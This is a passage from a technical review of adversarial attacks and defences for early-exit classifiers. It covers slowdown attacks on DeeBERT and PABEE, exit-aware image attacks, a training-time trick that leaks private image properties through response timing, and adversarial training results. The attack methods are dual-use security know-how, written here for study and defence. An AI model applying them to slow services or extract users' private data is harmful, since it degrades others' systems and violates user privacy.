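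Chen and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because it uses a single backbone. On BERT, the SAME attack removed 90% of DeeBERT's speed gain and 86% of PABEE's. However, the two models ran at different speeds, and the SlowBERT results suggest that speed affects how well such attacks work.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' settings allow exit rules to be compared at nearly equal speed, although they didn't design the study for this. The table pairs these settings on MRPC, a two-class task on which a confidence threshold works like an entropy threshold.

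| Backbone | Exit rule | Layers before | Layers after | Saved layers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | Confidence 0.85 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 71% |
| ALBERT | Patience 3 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 59% |
| ALBERT | Confidence 0.95 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 94% |
| ALBERT | Patience 5 | 7.1 | 11.2 | 84% |
| BERT | Confidence 0.85 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 89% |
| BERT | Patience 5 | 7.0 | 11.4 | 89% |
| BERT | Confidence 0.95 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 100% |
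| BERT | Patience 7 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 99% |

At similar speeds, patience was as vulnerable as confidence on BERT and somewhat less vulnerable on ALBERT. The evidence therefore favours Chen and colleagues. The strictness of the exit rule and the choice of backbone seem to matter more than the rule's complexity. Plain TextFooler slowed PastFuture so much that it might still have a weakness of its own, but nobody has compared it with the simpler rules at the same speed on the same backbone.

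### Texts that slow down other models

An attacker without access to the target model can reuse texts written to attack a similar model. Coalson and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on RTE and QQP and measured the loss of both speed and accuracy.

When the two models differed only in the random seed for training, the transferred texts caused 36% to 75% of the slowdown they caused on the model they were written for. PastFuture's efficacy on RTE, for example, fell from 0.50 to 0.25. The attack was less reliable when the models had the same backbone but different exit rules. Texts written for PABEE lowered PastFuture's efficacy on RTE from 0.50 to 0.29, but texts written for DeeBERT lowered it only to 0.40.

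WAFFLE's texts slow down a model with another backbone on some tasks, but by about as much as an ordinary attack would. Coalson and colleagues tested texts written for PABEE on BERT against PABEE on ALBERT, and their appendix covers all seven tasks. RTE and QQP were among the least affected, with efficacy falling by 0.01 and 0.02. Efficacy fell from 0.28 to 0.16 on MNLI, and from 0.32 to 0.22 on both MRPC and QNLI. Plain TextFooler, aimed directly at a PABEE model on ALBERT, left it with 0.17, 0.21 and 0.18 on the same three tasks.

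Chen and colleagues also found that the attacks transferred moderately between backbones. Texts that SAME generated for PABEE on ALBERT removed 17% to 30% of the speed gain of PABEE on BERT. DeeBERT was usually easier to slow than PABEE with texts generated for other models, losing 10% to 55% of its speed gain depending on the source model. Texts generated for a RoBERTa model had the least effect on PABEE, removing 12% to 19% of its speed gain. This may be partly because RoBERTa splits text into tokens differently from BERT.

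Image attacks can transfer to a different kind of adaptive network. Hong and colleagues tested SkipNet, which has no exits and saves computation by skipping layers in the middle, on images crafted against a multi-exit network. SkipNet's average computation saving fell from about 50% to 32%.

The attack that takes the least work adds the same word to every text to slow the classifier down. Coalson and colleagues tried 1,000 random words from BERT's vocabulary, putting each in front of a tenth of the SST-2 test sentences. The word that caused the most delay was "unable". On the full test set, it lowered efficacy by 9% and accuracy by 14%. Repeating it three times lowered efficacy by 18% but accuracy by only 3%. The effect is small compared with that of a tailored text, but the attacker has to search only once, and the 1,000 words probably didn't include the best trigger.

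### What the slow texts have in common

In a sample of 100 texts from MNLI and QQP, Coalson and colleagues found no relationship between the percentage of words WAFFLE changed and the number of extra layers the classifier ran before stopping.

Coalson and colleagues point to two kinds of change in the altered texts. One is a mismatch between subject and verb, as when "I'll twist him" becomes "I'll bending him". The other is a changed name, as when "Mount Olympus" becomes "Install Olympus". Of 100 altered QQP texts that slowed DeeBERT, 84% contained a mismatch and 31% a changed name. They suggest that such sentences were rare in BERT's training data, so its predictions on them are less confident.

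This can't be the whole explanation, because Coalson and colleagues found the same two patterns in texts from plain TextFooler and A2T, which caused little delay. A synonym search that pays little attention to grammar will produce many mismatches whatever its goal is, and they don't report how common mismatches were in texts that failed to slow the model. Bad grammar may make a text unlike the training data, but whether the classifiers end up undecided or confidently wrong seems to depend on the search's goal.

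### Whether the attack is worth the effort

Finding a slow text takes much more computation than the text wastes each time it is sent. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this for images, and the imbalance can be estimated for SlowBERT. On SST-2 at patience 7, the attack used 47 queries per text, and each query ran at least eight layers, for a total of at least 376. The finished text makes the victim run 3.3 extra layers each time, so the attacker would have to send it more than 100 times to waste as much computation as the search used. Someone who only wants to overload a server could send a larger number of ordinary texts instead.

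Slowdown attacks make more sense when the attacker can reuse a text, as a spammer might, or prepare it on another machine. They also matter when each answer has a deadline. Hong and colleagues simulated a small device that runs an image network up to its first exit and sends undecided inputs to a server. Normally, only 5% of CIFAR-10 images went to the server, and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. DeepSloth raised the share to 96% and the delay to about 11 milliseconds, while crafting an image took only about 2 milliseconds. Most of the delay came from the network connection, so the attack added more than the time needed to run a few extra layers.

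WAFFLE, SAME and SlowBERT all date from 2023. The September 2026 survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such attacks have since spread to models that generate text, where one harmless-looking prompt can trigger tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. An early-exit classifier is a much more limited target because its owner knows the worst case in advance. Gu and colleagues argue that whether a slowdown makes a service fail depends on how much spare time the system has, whether it enforces timeouts and which other users share the hardware. An owner who keeps enough capacity to run every layer on every input can withstand any of these attacks, but then early exit saves running costs without reducing the hardware needed.

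### Private information in the exit layer

Response time depends on the exit layer, so it can also leak information about the inputs. *Weaponizing the Exit*, from October 2026, considers a dishonest cloud company that supplies an image classifier and hosts it for users, but can't see their images or the results. Before releasing the model, the company trains it so that images with a private property tend to leave at one exit. That exit is trained to give high confidence for images with the property and low confidence for the rest, while earlier exits are trained to give low confidence for images with the property. The company can then infer the exit from the response time, with over 99% accuracy in the tests. For example, it could use a model that estimates age to learn which photographs show white men. Across ten properties in four image collections, the attack reached an average F1 score,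 which combines precision and recall, of 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best alternative. Accuracy on the model's official task fell by less than 1.3%, and in eight of the ten cases the speed-up fell by less than 0.1, so users would have little reason to suspect an attack. The experiments covered only image classifiers with a confidence rule, but a text classifier with the same rule would leak information in the same way.

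## Attacks on accuracy that target several exits at once

The 2020 TextFooler results suggested that PABEE resists attack because several exits are harder to fool than one. TextFooler is a weak test of that idea because it uses only the probabilities from the exit that produces the final prediction. An exit-aware attack uses the predictions of several exits to find a text or image that the model gets wrong. Almost all the evidence on such attacks against text classifiers comes from one experiment, while there is much more evidence for image classifiers.

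### SAME+

SAME lowers accuracy as a by-product of slowing the model down. Chen and colleagues also built a variant, SAME+, that rewards wrong answers directly. It gives an altered text the score:

score = exit layer + σ · (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right)

SAME+ sets σ to 0.5, so a wrong answer counts as much as half a layer of delay. Because exit layers are whole numbers, SAME+ never gives up a layer of delay to get an error. The second term only breaks ties between edits that make the text exit at the same layer. But ties must be common, because plain SAME already drives most texts to the last layers.

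The table gives accuracies for models on a BERT backbone, with exit settings that cost at most 2% of accuracy on ordinary text.

| Task | Model | Unaltered text | SAME, words | SAME+, words | SAME+, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | DeeBERT | 89.9 | 63.5 | 24.1 | 40.4 |
| SST-2 | PABEE | 90.8 | 64.2 | 20.1 | 45.4 |
| MNLI mismatched | DeeBERT | 85.4 | 53.0 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| MNLI mismatched | PABEE | 82.4 | 58.4 | 4.6 | 16.2 |

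The extra errors cost the attacker nothing, since every speed-up stayed within 0.01 of its value under plain SAME.

Patience gave no consistent protection. PABEE's accuracy under attack was 3 to 4 points lower than DeeBERT's when the attack changed words, and 2 to 5 points higher when it changed characters. These numbers can't be compared directly with those from the 2020 test, which used different models. Still, if PABEE's advantage over a confidence rule in that test came from the difficulty of fooling several exits, an advantage that large should have been visible here too.

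Chen and colleagues explain that SAME makes the classifiers disagree, which sends most inputs to the last classifier. The output then depends on that classifier alone, without the protection of the other eleven.

The speed-ups support this explanation. They also allow a rough estimate, which Chen and colleagues don't make, of how the model would do without early exits. On MNLI, PABEE's speed-up under SAME+ was 1.00. Allowing for rounding, the model ran an average of at least 11.94 of its 12 layers, so at most 6% of the texts stopped early. It got 95.4% of all the texts wrong, so the last classifier must have got at least 89% wrong. If the same PABEE model ran all its layers on these texts, it would therefore be right at most 11% of the time.

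The same reasoning gives at most 26% for DeeBERT, at a speed-up of 1.01. This figure is more interesting because DeeBERT's backbone and last classifier come from ordinary fine-tuning. If Chen and colleagues trained it in the standard way, running all its layers makes it an ordinary full-depth BERT, and most of the texts that fooled DeeBERT would fool that BERT too. The SAME+ results are therefore evidence against patience as a defence, but they don't show that early-exit models are easier to attack than full-depth ones.

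Chen and colleagues didn't attack a full-depth model under the same rules, so there is no direct comparison. SAME+ also needs the model's gradients, which few real attackers have. Unlike TextFooler, the word version of SAME+ isn't limited to synonyms. If it replaces "dull" with "superb" and the classifier correctly changes its answer to "positive", the test still counts an error.

The character version avoids most of this problem, because a reader can usually recognize a misspelled word. It still cut both models' accuracy on MNLI to between 14% and 16%, so changed meanings can't explain the whole drop.

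### Three ways to attack an image network with several exits

Image classification is the most widely studied setting for multi-exit networks, according to *Weaponizing the Exit*. Images are also easier to attack systematically than text, because an attacker can follow the gradient instead of searching through words. The usual method, PGD, takes many small steps that each raise the network's loss. In the CIFAR experiments below, the attacker knows the weights and may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range.

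With several exits there are several losses to raise. Hu and colleagues defined three options for a network with N exits:

- A single attack raises the loss of one chosen exit.
- An average attack raises the mean of all N losses.
- A max-average attack makes N images, one from each single attack, and keeps the one with the highest mean loss over all exits.

They tested a 38-layer ResNet with seven exits and an entropy rule on CIFAR-10. They trained one copy normally and the others adversarially, using different kinds of attack. The table shows accuracy under attack in per cent.

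| Attack at test time | Ordinary training | Trained on final-exit attacks | Trained on average attacks | Trained on max-average attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, final exit | 0.1 | 42.7 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Single, exit 2 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 |
| Average | 0.0 | 9.1 | 42.1 | 43.3 |
| Max-average | 0.0 | 7.2 | 40.5 | 43.4 |
| Worst of nine attacks | 0.0 | 5.6 | 40.5 | 43.3 |
| Computation saved | 63% | 39% | 28% | 27% |

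The network trained on final-exit attacks has 42.7% accuracy when the attacker targets the final exit, but only 5.6% when the attacker targets exit 2. Images altered to fool exit 2 can leave by exits that training did not protect, and a test that attacked only the final exit would not have revealed this weakness.

Max-average training closed that gap. Its worst result, 43.3%, is slightly above the 42.3% of a single-exit ResNet-38 with adversarial training, and the network used 27% less computation. On another backbone, MobileNetV2, the two kinds of network were nearly tied, at 47.0% and 46.9%, and the multi-exit network used 30% less computation. A difference of one percentage point on a single trained network is weak evidence of extra robustness. There is stronger evidence that these networks saved computation by stopping early on many images without becoming easier to fool.

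The undefended ResNet, however, saved 63% of its computation, more than twice as much as the defended one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a stronger defence makes inputs pass through more layers before the network is confident enough to answer.

### Attacks that spread from one exit to another

The 5.6% result depended on attacks failing to carry over between exits, since final-exit training didn't protect exit 2. An attacker cares about how often a single altered image fools several exits. *NEO-KD* measured this on CIFAR-100 and proposed a way to reduce it.

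The method adds two terms to adversarial training. The first trains each exit's output for an attacked image to match the average output of that exit and its neighbours for the original image. The second spreads each exit's remaining probability over a different set of wrong classes, so that the exits are less likely to make the same mistake. With 100 classes and seven exits, each exit gets 14 wrong classes.

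NEO-KD improved accuracy under the average attack from 40.0% to 44.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 25.6% to 30.0% on ImageNet, where the pixel changes were smaller. It also needed 48% fewer operations to match the best accuracy of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

The average rate at which attacks spread between exits fell from 23.7% with plain adversarial training to 20.1% with NEO-KD, which the paper attributes to weaker dependence between exits. However, the attacks' average success rate at the exits they targeted also fell, from 77% to 61%. Dividing the spread rate by the success rate at the target gives 0.31 for plain adversarial training and 0.33 for NEO-KD. So the exits became harder to fool, but an attack that worked on one exit was about as likely as before to work on another.

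The separate tests of the two terms fit this interpretation. Used alone, the term that gives exits different wrong classes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40.0% to 39.0%. The large gain appeared only when the two terms were combined. The NEO-KD results are good evidence that training can protect many exits at once, but much weaker evidence that it can make their errors independent.

### When the attacker targets the wrong exit

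Xu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* (CVPR 2025) that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness of multi-exit networks because the attacks often targeted different exits from the ones the network used to answer. They called this attack-defence mismatch.

Their clearest example is a ResNet-18 with four exits that always answers from exit 3. Under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was:

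| Exit attacked | Accuracy of exit 3 |
|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 75.4% |
| Exit 2 | 65.8% |
| Exit 3 | 45.9% |
| Exit 4 | about 56% |
| All four, averaged | 52.1% |

Attacking a neighbouring exit left accuracy 10 to 20 points higher than attacking exit 3 itself. Attacking all four exits was also less effective, because the attack used part of its small pixel budget on exits that didn't produce the prediction. An exit-aware attack can therefore target too many exits as well as too few.

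The evaluation method AIMER chooses which exits to attack by estimating accuracy under attack. It first tries every combination of attacked and answering exits on a small sample of images and records the accuracy for each. It then works out how often the network answers from each exit. Finally, it uses any standard attack algorithm on the set of exits for which the expected accuracy under attack is lowest.

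In its headline result, AIMER measured robustness 13.52 points lower than earlier methods did under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The ResNet-18 above, which always answers from exit 3, scored 42.40% under AIMER and 55.92% under the earlier methods. AIMER got the lower figure by attacking exit 3, whereas the only single-exit attack in the comparison targeted exit 4. The worst-case test of Hu and colleagues, which tries a single-exit attack on every exit, would also have found the weakness.

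The gap was much smaller for networks that actually exit early. Across six networks with a confidence rule, AIMER's result under AutoAttack was less than one point below the best earlier method's. Under PGD, the largest difference was 4.7 points, for an MSDNet, an image network designed with several exits.

### The attack as a game

Xu and colleagues treat the choice of exits as a two-player game. The attacker chooses which exits to attack, and the defender chooses which exits to use for predictions. The payoff is the network's accuracy, which the defender tries to maximize and the attacker tries to minimize. In the small example below, the values for exit 3 are rounded from the measurements above, and the values for exit 4 are invented.

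| | Defender answers from exit 3 | Defender answers from exit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker targets exit 3 | 46% | 58% |
| Attacker targets exit 4 | 56% | 48% |

A defender who always answers from exit 4 gets 48% accuracy, because the attacker will target that exit. Always using exit 3 gives 46%. If the defender tosses a coin for each image to choose between the two exits, accuracy is (46 + 58)/2 = 52% under an attack on exit 3 and (56 + 48)/2 = 52% under an attack on exit 4. The coin toss therefore gains four points over always using exit 4, without changing the network's weights. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

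NEED, the defence that Xu and colleagues propose, solves the full version of this game and picks the answering exits at random with the resulting probabilities. Its largest advertised gain over a single-exit network is 5.58 points, for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an adversarial training method called FAT, although the same results include a gain of 5.71 points with another training method. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the four adversarially trained versions of that network gained only 0.4 to 1.5 points. Without adversarial training, the network with NEED had 0.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, so random exits cannot replace adversarial training.

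The game also assumes that the attacker gets one attempt. An attacker who can submit the same image three times to the coin-tossing defender has a 7 in 8 chance of reaching the attacked exit at least once.

### A full-depth control for images

In the NEED experiments, Xu and colleagues tested multi-exit networks both with early exit and with every answer taken from the main exit at the end, a comparison that is missing for text. The table combines their results with those in the supplement to *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*. All figures are accuracies under PGD attacks guided by AIMER. VGG-16 classified house numbers from the SVHN collection, and the other networks classified CIFAR-10 images.

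| Network | Single-exit network | Multi-exit, always the main exit | Multi-exit, early exit | NEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| VGG-16 | 43.4 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 45.3 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| L2W-DEN | – | 32.8 | 44.1 | 48.0 |
| RANet | – | 38.0 | 44.2 | 45.9 |

The early-exit version of WideResNet was 5.4 points more robust than the single-exit network, but so was the control, a multi-exit version that never stopped early. So the gain came from the different training or the added classifiers. On all three standard backbones, stopping early changed robustness by less than a point.

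L2W-DEN and RANet, both designed for early exit, gained 11 and 6 points from it. Some of that gain may come from mismatch that AIMER failed to remove. AIMER treats a confidence rule as if it chose exits at random with fixed frequencies, but the choice depends on the image, and the attacker can influence it. An attack that also steered the image towards a weak exit might do more damage.

### Middle layers that still see the right class

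Several studies have found that when an attack targets a network's final answer, the correct class can still be detected in the middle layers. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) describe an attack that makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a car, although the middle layers still represent a dog.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, used this to classify attacked images without adversarial training. They averaged the feature vectors of each class at several depths of a ResNet-18. For an image that looked attacked, they found the nearest class average at each of three middle depths and chose the class by vote. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from 4.9% with the standard output to 46.1%, close to the 50.7% of an adversarially trained network.

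However, their attack targeted only the standard output, so the 46.1% is a case of mismatch. It shows that such attacks often fail to fool the middle layers, but an attacker who knew about the vote could target those layers too.

Tests of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence show how much the choice of attack can matter. The defence feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of many layers with a rule called CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax rescales the layers' scores and takes one of the higher ones instead of the mean, so that a single fooled layer can't determine the prediction. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested the defence on 100 images per data set. Accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, but only 11% and 14%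 under their own attacks.

The most useful step was to replace CrossMax with a plain average of the layers, attack that version, and try the resulting images on the real defence. This alone cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54% to 33%. Averaging the gradient over the random noise and running a longer, better tuned attack accounted for the rest of the drop. CrossMax had been masking the useful gradients, much as DeeBERT's changing exits seem to misdirect TextFooler.

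### What may carry over to text

The warning about mismatch probably carries over best to text, because it doesn't depend on pixels. A text classifier can look robust when an attack targets the wrong exit, and TextFooler doesn't control which exit it targets.

The encouraging results are harder to apply to text classifiers because the image networks that matched full-depth robustness all had adversarial training, which DeeBERT and PABEE normally don't. With ordinary training, the seven-exit ResNet's accuracy fell to about 0% whichever exit Hu and colleagues attacked. This may not be a good guide to the effect of word substitutions, since pixel attacks are so strong against undefended networks, but it doesn't support the idea that having several exits is enough to protect a model.

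The number of classes also affects whether fooled exits agree. With 100 classes, two fooled exits can give different wrong answers, which would interrupt a run of agreement. A two-class task such as SST-2 has only one wrong class, so fooled exits always agree. NEO-KD's method of giving each exit its own wrong classes can't work there, because all twelve exits would have to share that one class.

Exits in a 12-layer BERT are also only one layer apart, so an attack on one exit may fool the others more easily than it would in an image network with widely spaced exits. None of these image experiments used a patience rule.

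AIMER would be hard to apply. Four exits form 15 sets, but twelve form 4,095, and a table of every attack against every defence would have almost 17 million cells. The shortcut that broke CrossMax needs much less computation. An attacker could average the probabilities of all twelve exits, run TextFooler's search against that average, and then test the altered texts on PABEE, on DeeBERT and on the same models at full depth. The average wouldn't jump when an edit changed where the model stops, so the search would have a steadier signal.

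## Adversarial training and the loss of early exits

All the image networks that withstood exit-aware attacks had been adversarially trained. When Coalson and colleagues adversarially trained an early-exit text classifier, it almost stopped exiting early and became easier to fool. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training made the speed-up harder to attack. The apparent conflict may arise because Coalson's team kept the exit rule fixed and measured the speed, while Chen's team kept the speed fixed and didn't report the accuracy.

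### Training on attacked texts

Yoo and Qi first train a model on ordinary text for one pass through the data. Before each of the next three passes, A2T attacks the current model until it has produced enough altered texts to equal 20% of the training set. The model then trains on the original and altered texts together, with the original labels, and minimises:

L(original text) + α · L(altered text), with α = 1

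Adversarial training requires new altered texts for each pass because the model changes as it learns. Image researchers usually make new attacks at every training step, but a text attack is a slow search that often requires other neural networks, which use memory the model also needs.

In an early-exit model, it also matters which exits learn from the altered texts. PABEE's weighted loss covers every exit, so all of them learn from altered texts added to the training data. DeeBERT trains its internal classifiers in a separate second stage, so they learn from altered texts only if that stage includes those texts.

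Even at full depth, this training gives uneven protection. The table shows how often attacks on BERT succeeded before and after A2T training.

| Data | A2T attack | TextFooler attack |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| Yelp | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| SNLI | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% |

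The training worked well against A2T but barely helped against TextFooler on short reviews, probably because A2T has stricter similarity checks. A2T could fool the original model on only a fifth of the short reviews, so the model never trained on most of the edits that TextFooler can make.

The trained model correctly classified 58% of the short reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the original BERT. But when TextFooler attacked the trained model directly, its new edits fooled the model 91% of the time. A fair test therefore has to attack the model again after training, as both early-exit studies did.

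### A slower model that is no more robust

Coalson and colleagues trained PABEE on RTE and SST-2, attacking 20% of the texts in each batch. For one set of models, they generated the attacked texts with A2T, and for another, with the A2T version of WAFFLE. They then attacked the trained models with TextFooler and WAFFLE. The layer counts below are estimates from the reported efficacies.

| Task | Training texts | Patience | Layers run | Accuracy, unaltered | Under TextFooler | Under WAFFLE |
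|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | ordinary | 6 | 9.6 | 79 | 34 | 57 |
| RTE | A2T | 6 | 12.0 | 81 | 8 | 60 |
| RTE | A2T | 2 | 10.9 | 72 | 24 | 59 |
| RTE | WAFFLE | 6 | 12.0 | 78 | 7 | 56 |
| RTE | WAFFLE | 2 | 4.7 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| SST-2 | ordinary | 6 | 8.1 | 93 | 22 | 50 |
| SST-2 | A2T | 6 | 12.0 | 92 | 5 | 59 |
| SST-2 | A2T | 2 | 11.5 | 89 | 10 | 56 |
| SST-2 | WAFFLE | 6 | 12.0 | 92 | 6 | 61 |
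| SST-2 | WAFFLE | 2 | 11.9 | 90 | 7 | 57 |

At patience 6, the adversarially trained models had an efficacy of 0.04, so WAFFLE had no speed-up left to take away.

At patience 6, the A2T-trained model ran every layer, but TextFooler fooled it more often than the ordinarily trained model, which often stopped early. The two models' different weights may explain the gap, but running more layers isn't enough to make a model robust, so skipping the deeper layers can't be the only reason early-exit models are easy to fool.

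The A2T-trained model's 5% on SST-2 is about what one would expect from an undefended full-depth model. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran TextFooler on ordinary full-depth BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models trained on a smaller version of SST-2, and the models' accuracy fell from 92–95% to 7–9%. A2T training therefore seems to have given PABEE no protection against TextFooler, much as it gave BERT almost none on short reviews.

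Adversarial training helped slightly against WAFFLE. Under this attack, the A2T-trained model at patience 6 was 3 points more accurate than the ordinary one on RTE and 9 points more on SST-2. But WAFFLE is designed to make the exits' predictions uncertain, so TextFooler is the better test of how easily an attacker can cause errors.

Coalson and colleagues lowered the patience to 2 to restore early exits. On RTE, the A2T-trained model then saved about one layer and lost nine points of accuracy on ordinary text. It was still slower and less accurate than the ordinary model at patience 6. The same was true on SST-2.

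### The model stuck at 53%

The WAFFLE-trained RTE model at patience 2 had 53% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.65 on unaltered text and under both attacks. These scores probably stayed the same because the model gave the same answer to every example, not because it was robust.

In RTE's validation set, 146 of the 277 sentence pairs have the more common label. A model that always chose that label would score 52.7%, and changing the words would not change its predictions. A model that used the sentences would almost certainly have lost some accuracy under attack. The A2T-trained model's accuracy at the same patience fell from 72% to 24% under TextFooler.

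The reported efficacy of 0.65 suggests that the twelve classifiers don't always give the same label. If they did, every input would exit at layer 3, and the efficacy would be about 0.79. An efficacy of 0.65 corresponds to an average of 4.7 layers, so some of the first few classifiers must disagree.

With the same kind of training, the model was 78% accurate at patience 6. Patience only determines when PABEE stops, so Coalson and colleagues may have used the same weights for both tests. If so, the last classifier still worked and only the early exits had become useless.

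### Exits that agree less often than coin tosses

The SST-2 results also suggest that the early exits were not working properly. At patience 2, PABEE stops as soon as three classifiers in a row agree. If each classifier chose between two labels by coin toss, the model would run 6.4 layers on average. The A2T-trained model ran 11.5 on SST-2 and 10.9 on RTE, even on unaltered text, so its neighbouring classifiers agreed much less often than random guesses would.

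Ordinary training doesn't cause this loss of early exits. Chen and colleagues' ALBERT-based PABEE model ran only 3.4 layers on average on SST-2 and lost at most 4% of its accuracy. Its patience must have been 2 or less, because a patience of 3 limits the speed-up to 3 times, and this model reached 3.56 times.

The layer count also limits how accurate the A2T-trained model's exits can have been. Stopping by layer 9 saves at least three layers, but the average saving on SST-2 was only about half a layer, so at most about 17% of the texts can have stopped by then. If classifiers 7, 8 and 9 are all right, they agree and the model stops, so all three can have been right on at most about 17% of the texts. At least one of them was wrong on each of the other texts, so their average error rate must have been above 25%, while the whole model was 89% accurate.

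Coalson and colleagues interpret their results as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness to slowdown. But the middle exits were unreliable even on ordinary text, and a problem in how the team trained or ran these models could also explain that. They don't report the accuracy of each exit, which would help settle the question. The models also became slower without becoming more robust to TextFooler. The experiment shows that adversarial training can fail on an early-exit model, but not that a robust model has to be slow.

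### Resetting the exit rule after training

Chen and colleagues instead attacked every text in the training set once, using the original model, and trained a new model on equal numbers of original and altered texts. PWWS, one of the attacks they used for training, takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. They then adjusted the entropy threshold or patience so that the new model was as fast on ordinary text as the original, and attacked the new model with SAME.

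The table shows speed-ups for DeeBERT on BERT and PABEE on ALBERT.

| Model and task | Original, unaltered text | Original under SAME | Trained on TextFooler, under SAME | Trained on PWWS, under SAME | Trained on SAME, under SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT, MRPC | 1.98 | 1.09 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| PABEE, MRPC | 3.45 | 1.32 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 3.20 |
| DeeBERT, RTE | 1.71 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
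| PABEE, RTE | 1.85 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

Training on TextFooler's texts raised the average speed-up under attack from 1.18 to 1.58, compared with 2.25 on unaltered text. Training on SAME's texts gave the highest average, 1.78, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these texts protect speed better than texts from attacks on accuracy. But SAME training has the highest average only because of PABEE on MRPC, where it raised the speed-up from 1.32 to 3.20. TextFooler training did slightly better in the other three cases.

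Because Chen and colleagues reset the exit rule, this experiment could not have shown a loss of early exits like the one in the WAFFLE study. If training makes the model exit later, a higher entropy threshold or a lower patience restores the speed. The model then accepts less reliable answers, so accuracy falls instead of speed. The results include no accuracy figures for the retrained models, on ordinary or attacked text.

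A high speed-up under attack can be misleading if it is reported without accuracy. On a two-class task, entropy can't exceed 0.69, so a DeeBERT model with a threshold of 0.7 exits at layer 1 on every input. No attack can reduce its speed-up of 12, but its answers may be little better than guesses. The RTE model stuck at 53% accuracy also kept all of its speed under attack, so judged by speed alone, it would look like the most successful defence in either study.

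PABEE's recovery on MRPC needs an accuracy figure more than any other result in the table, because a model could answer "paraphrase" almost every time, exit early and still score about 68% on this task. There is no evidence that the retrained model did this, but we can't rule it out from the speed-up alone.

Matching the speed is also harder for PABEE than for DeeBERT, because patience must be a whole number. In a 12-layer model, raising patience from 2 to 3 lowers the maximum speed-up from 4 to 3. The retrained PABEE models may therefore have been somewhat faster or slower on ordinary text than the originals, which would affect their speed-ups under attack.

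Still, the experiment shows that training can make a model harder to slow down. Every retrained model was faster under attack than the original, although for DeeBERT on RTE the gain from PWWS training was only 0.01. The experiment can't show whether the models became less accurate as a result.

### Measuring the trade-off

To measure a trade-off, a study has to report accuracy and speed for the same models, with and without attacks. Hong and colleagues did this for a VGG-16 image network on CIFAR-10. They first trained the network on attacked images, then added exits and trained them in several ways. For each version, they set the exit rule to save as much computation as possible while losing no more than 5% of the network's best accuracy.

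| Attack used to train the exits | Efficacy, unaltered | Efficacy under DeepSloth | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under average attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary network) | 0.77 | 0.01 | 89% | 10% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 | 0.44 | 72% | 14% |
| standard attack on accuracy | 0.61 | 0.33 | 72% | 23% |
| max-average attack | 0.57 | 0.32 | 72% | 30% |
| average attack | 0.53 | 0.32 | 72% | 35% |

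The more accurate a network was under the average attack, the less computation it saved on ordinary images. But the defended networks kept at least two thirds of the original efficacy, so adversarial training doesn't have to eliminate the benefit of early exits.

Training the exits on DeepSloth's images protected speed best but did little to keep the answers correct. This is another reason Chen and colleagues' speed-ups can't be used to judge whether their retrained text models were harder to fool.

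The same table for text would need results for PABEE and DeeBERT at several exit settings, each trained with and without attacked texts. It would then show how much accuracy the models lose from training on attacked texts when speed is equal, and how much speed they lose when accuracy is equal. The table would also need the accuracy of each exit, to reveal failures like those in the WAFFLE study.

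### Training without attacked texts

Some newer defences don't use attacked texts. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, the strongest of these used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a number, here 10, before turning them into probabilities during training. This softens the probabilities, so the model has to separate the classes more clearly to reach the same loss. Wang and Lin's own version also adjusts the divisor according to the entropy of each prediction. This version raised full-depth BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 43.3% on SST-2, without lowering accuracy on ordinary text. Three methods that train on small changes to the word vectors reached 8.6% to 10.7%.

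Temperature scaling also adds little training time. Training RoBERTa on SST-2 took about 1.1 times as long with it, and 2.6 to 6.3 times as long with the three word-vector methods.

Wang and Lin tested only full-depth models. On an early-exit model, the entropy threshold would need resetting after training, because the method changes how confident the classifiers are. PABEE's rule uses only the predicted labels, so it wouldn't need this. Both kinds of model would also need testing on texts written to fool another model, because some of the 43.3% could come from the attack's search being misled.

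## Defences that add computation to each query

Adversarial training requires extra computation once, before the model goes into service. Other defences add computation every time a text arrives. They run more layers, rewrite the text, classify several versions of it or correct the vectors inside the network. Early exit exists only to save computation, so a defence that uses more than the exits save makes the system slower than a plain full-depth model.

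### When a defence uses up the saving

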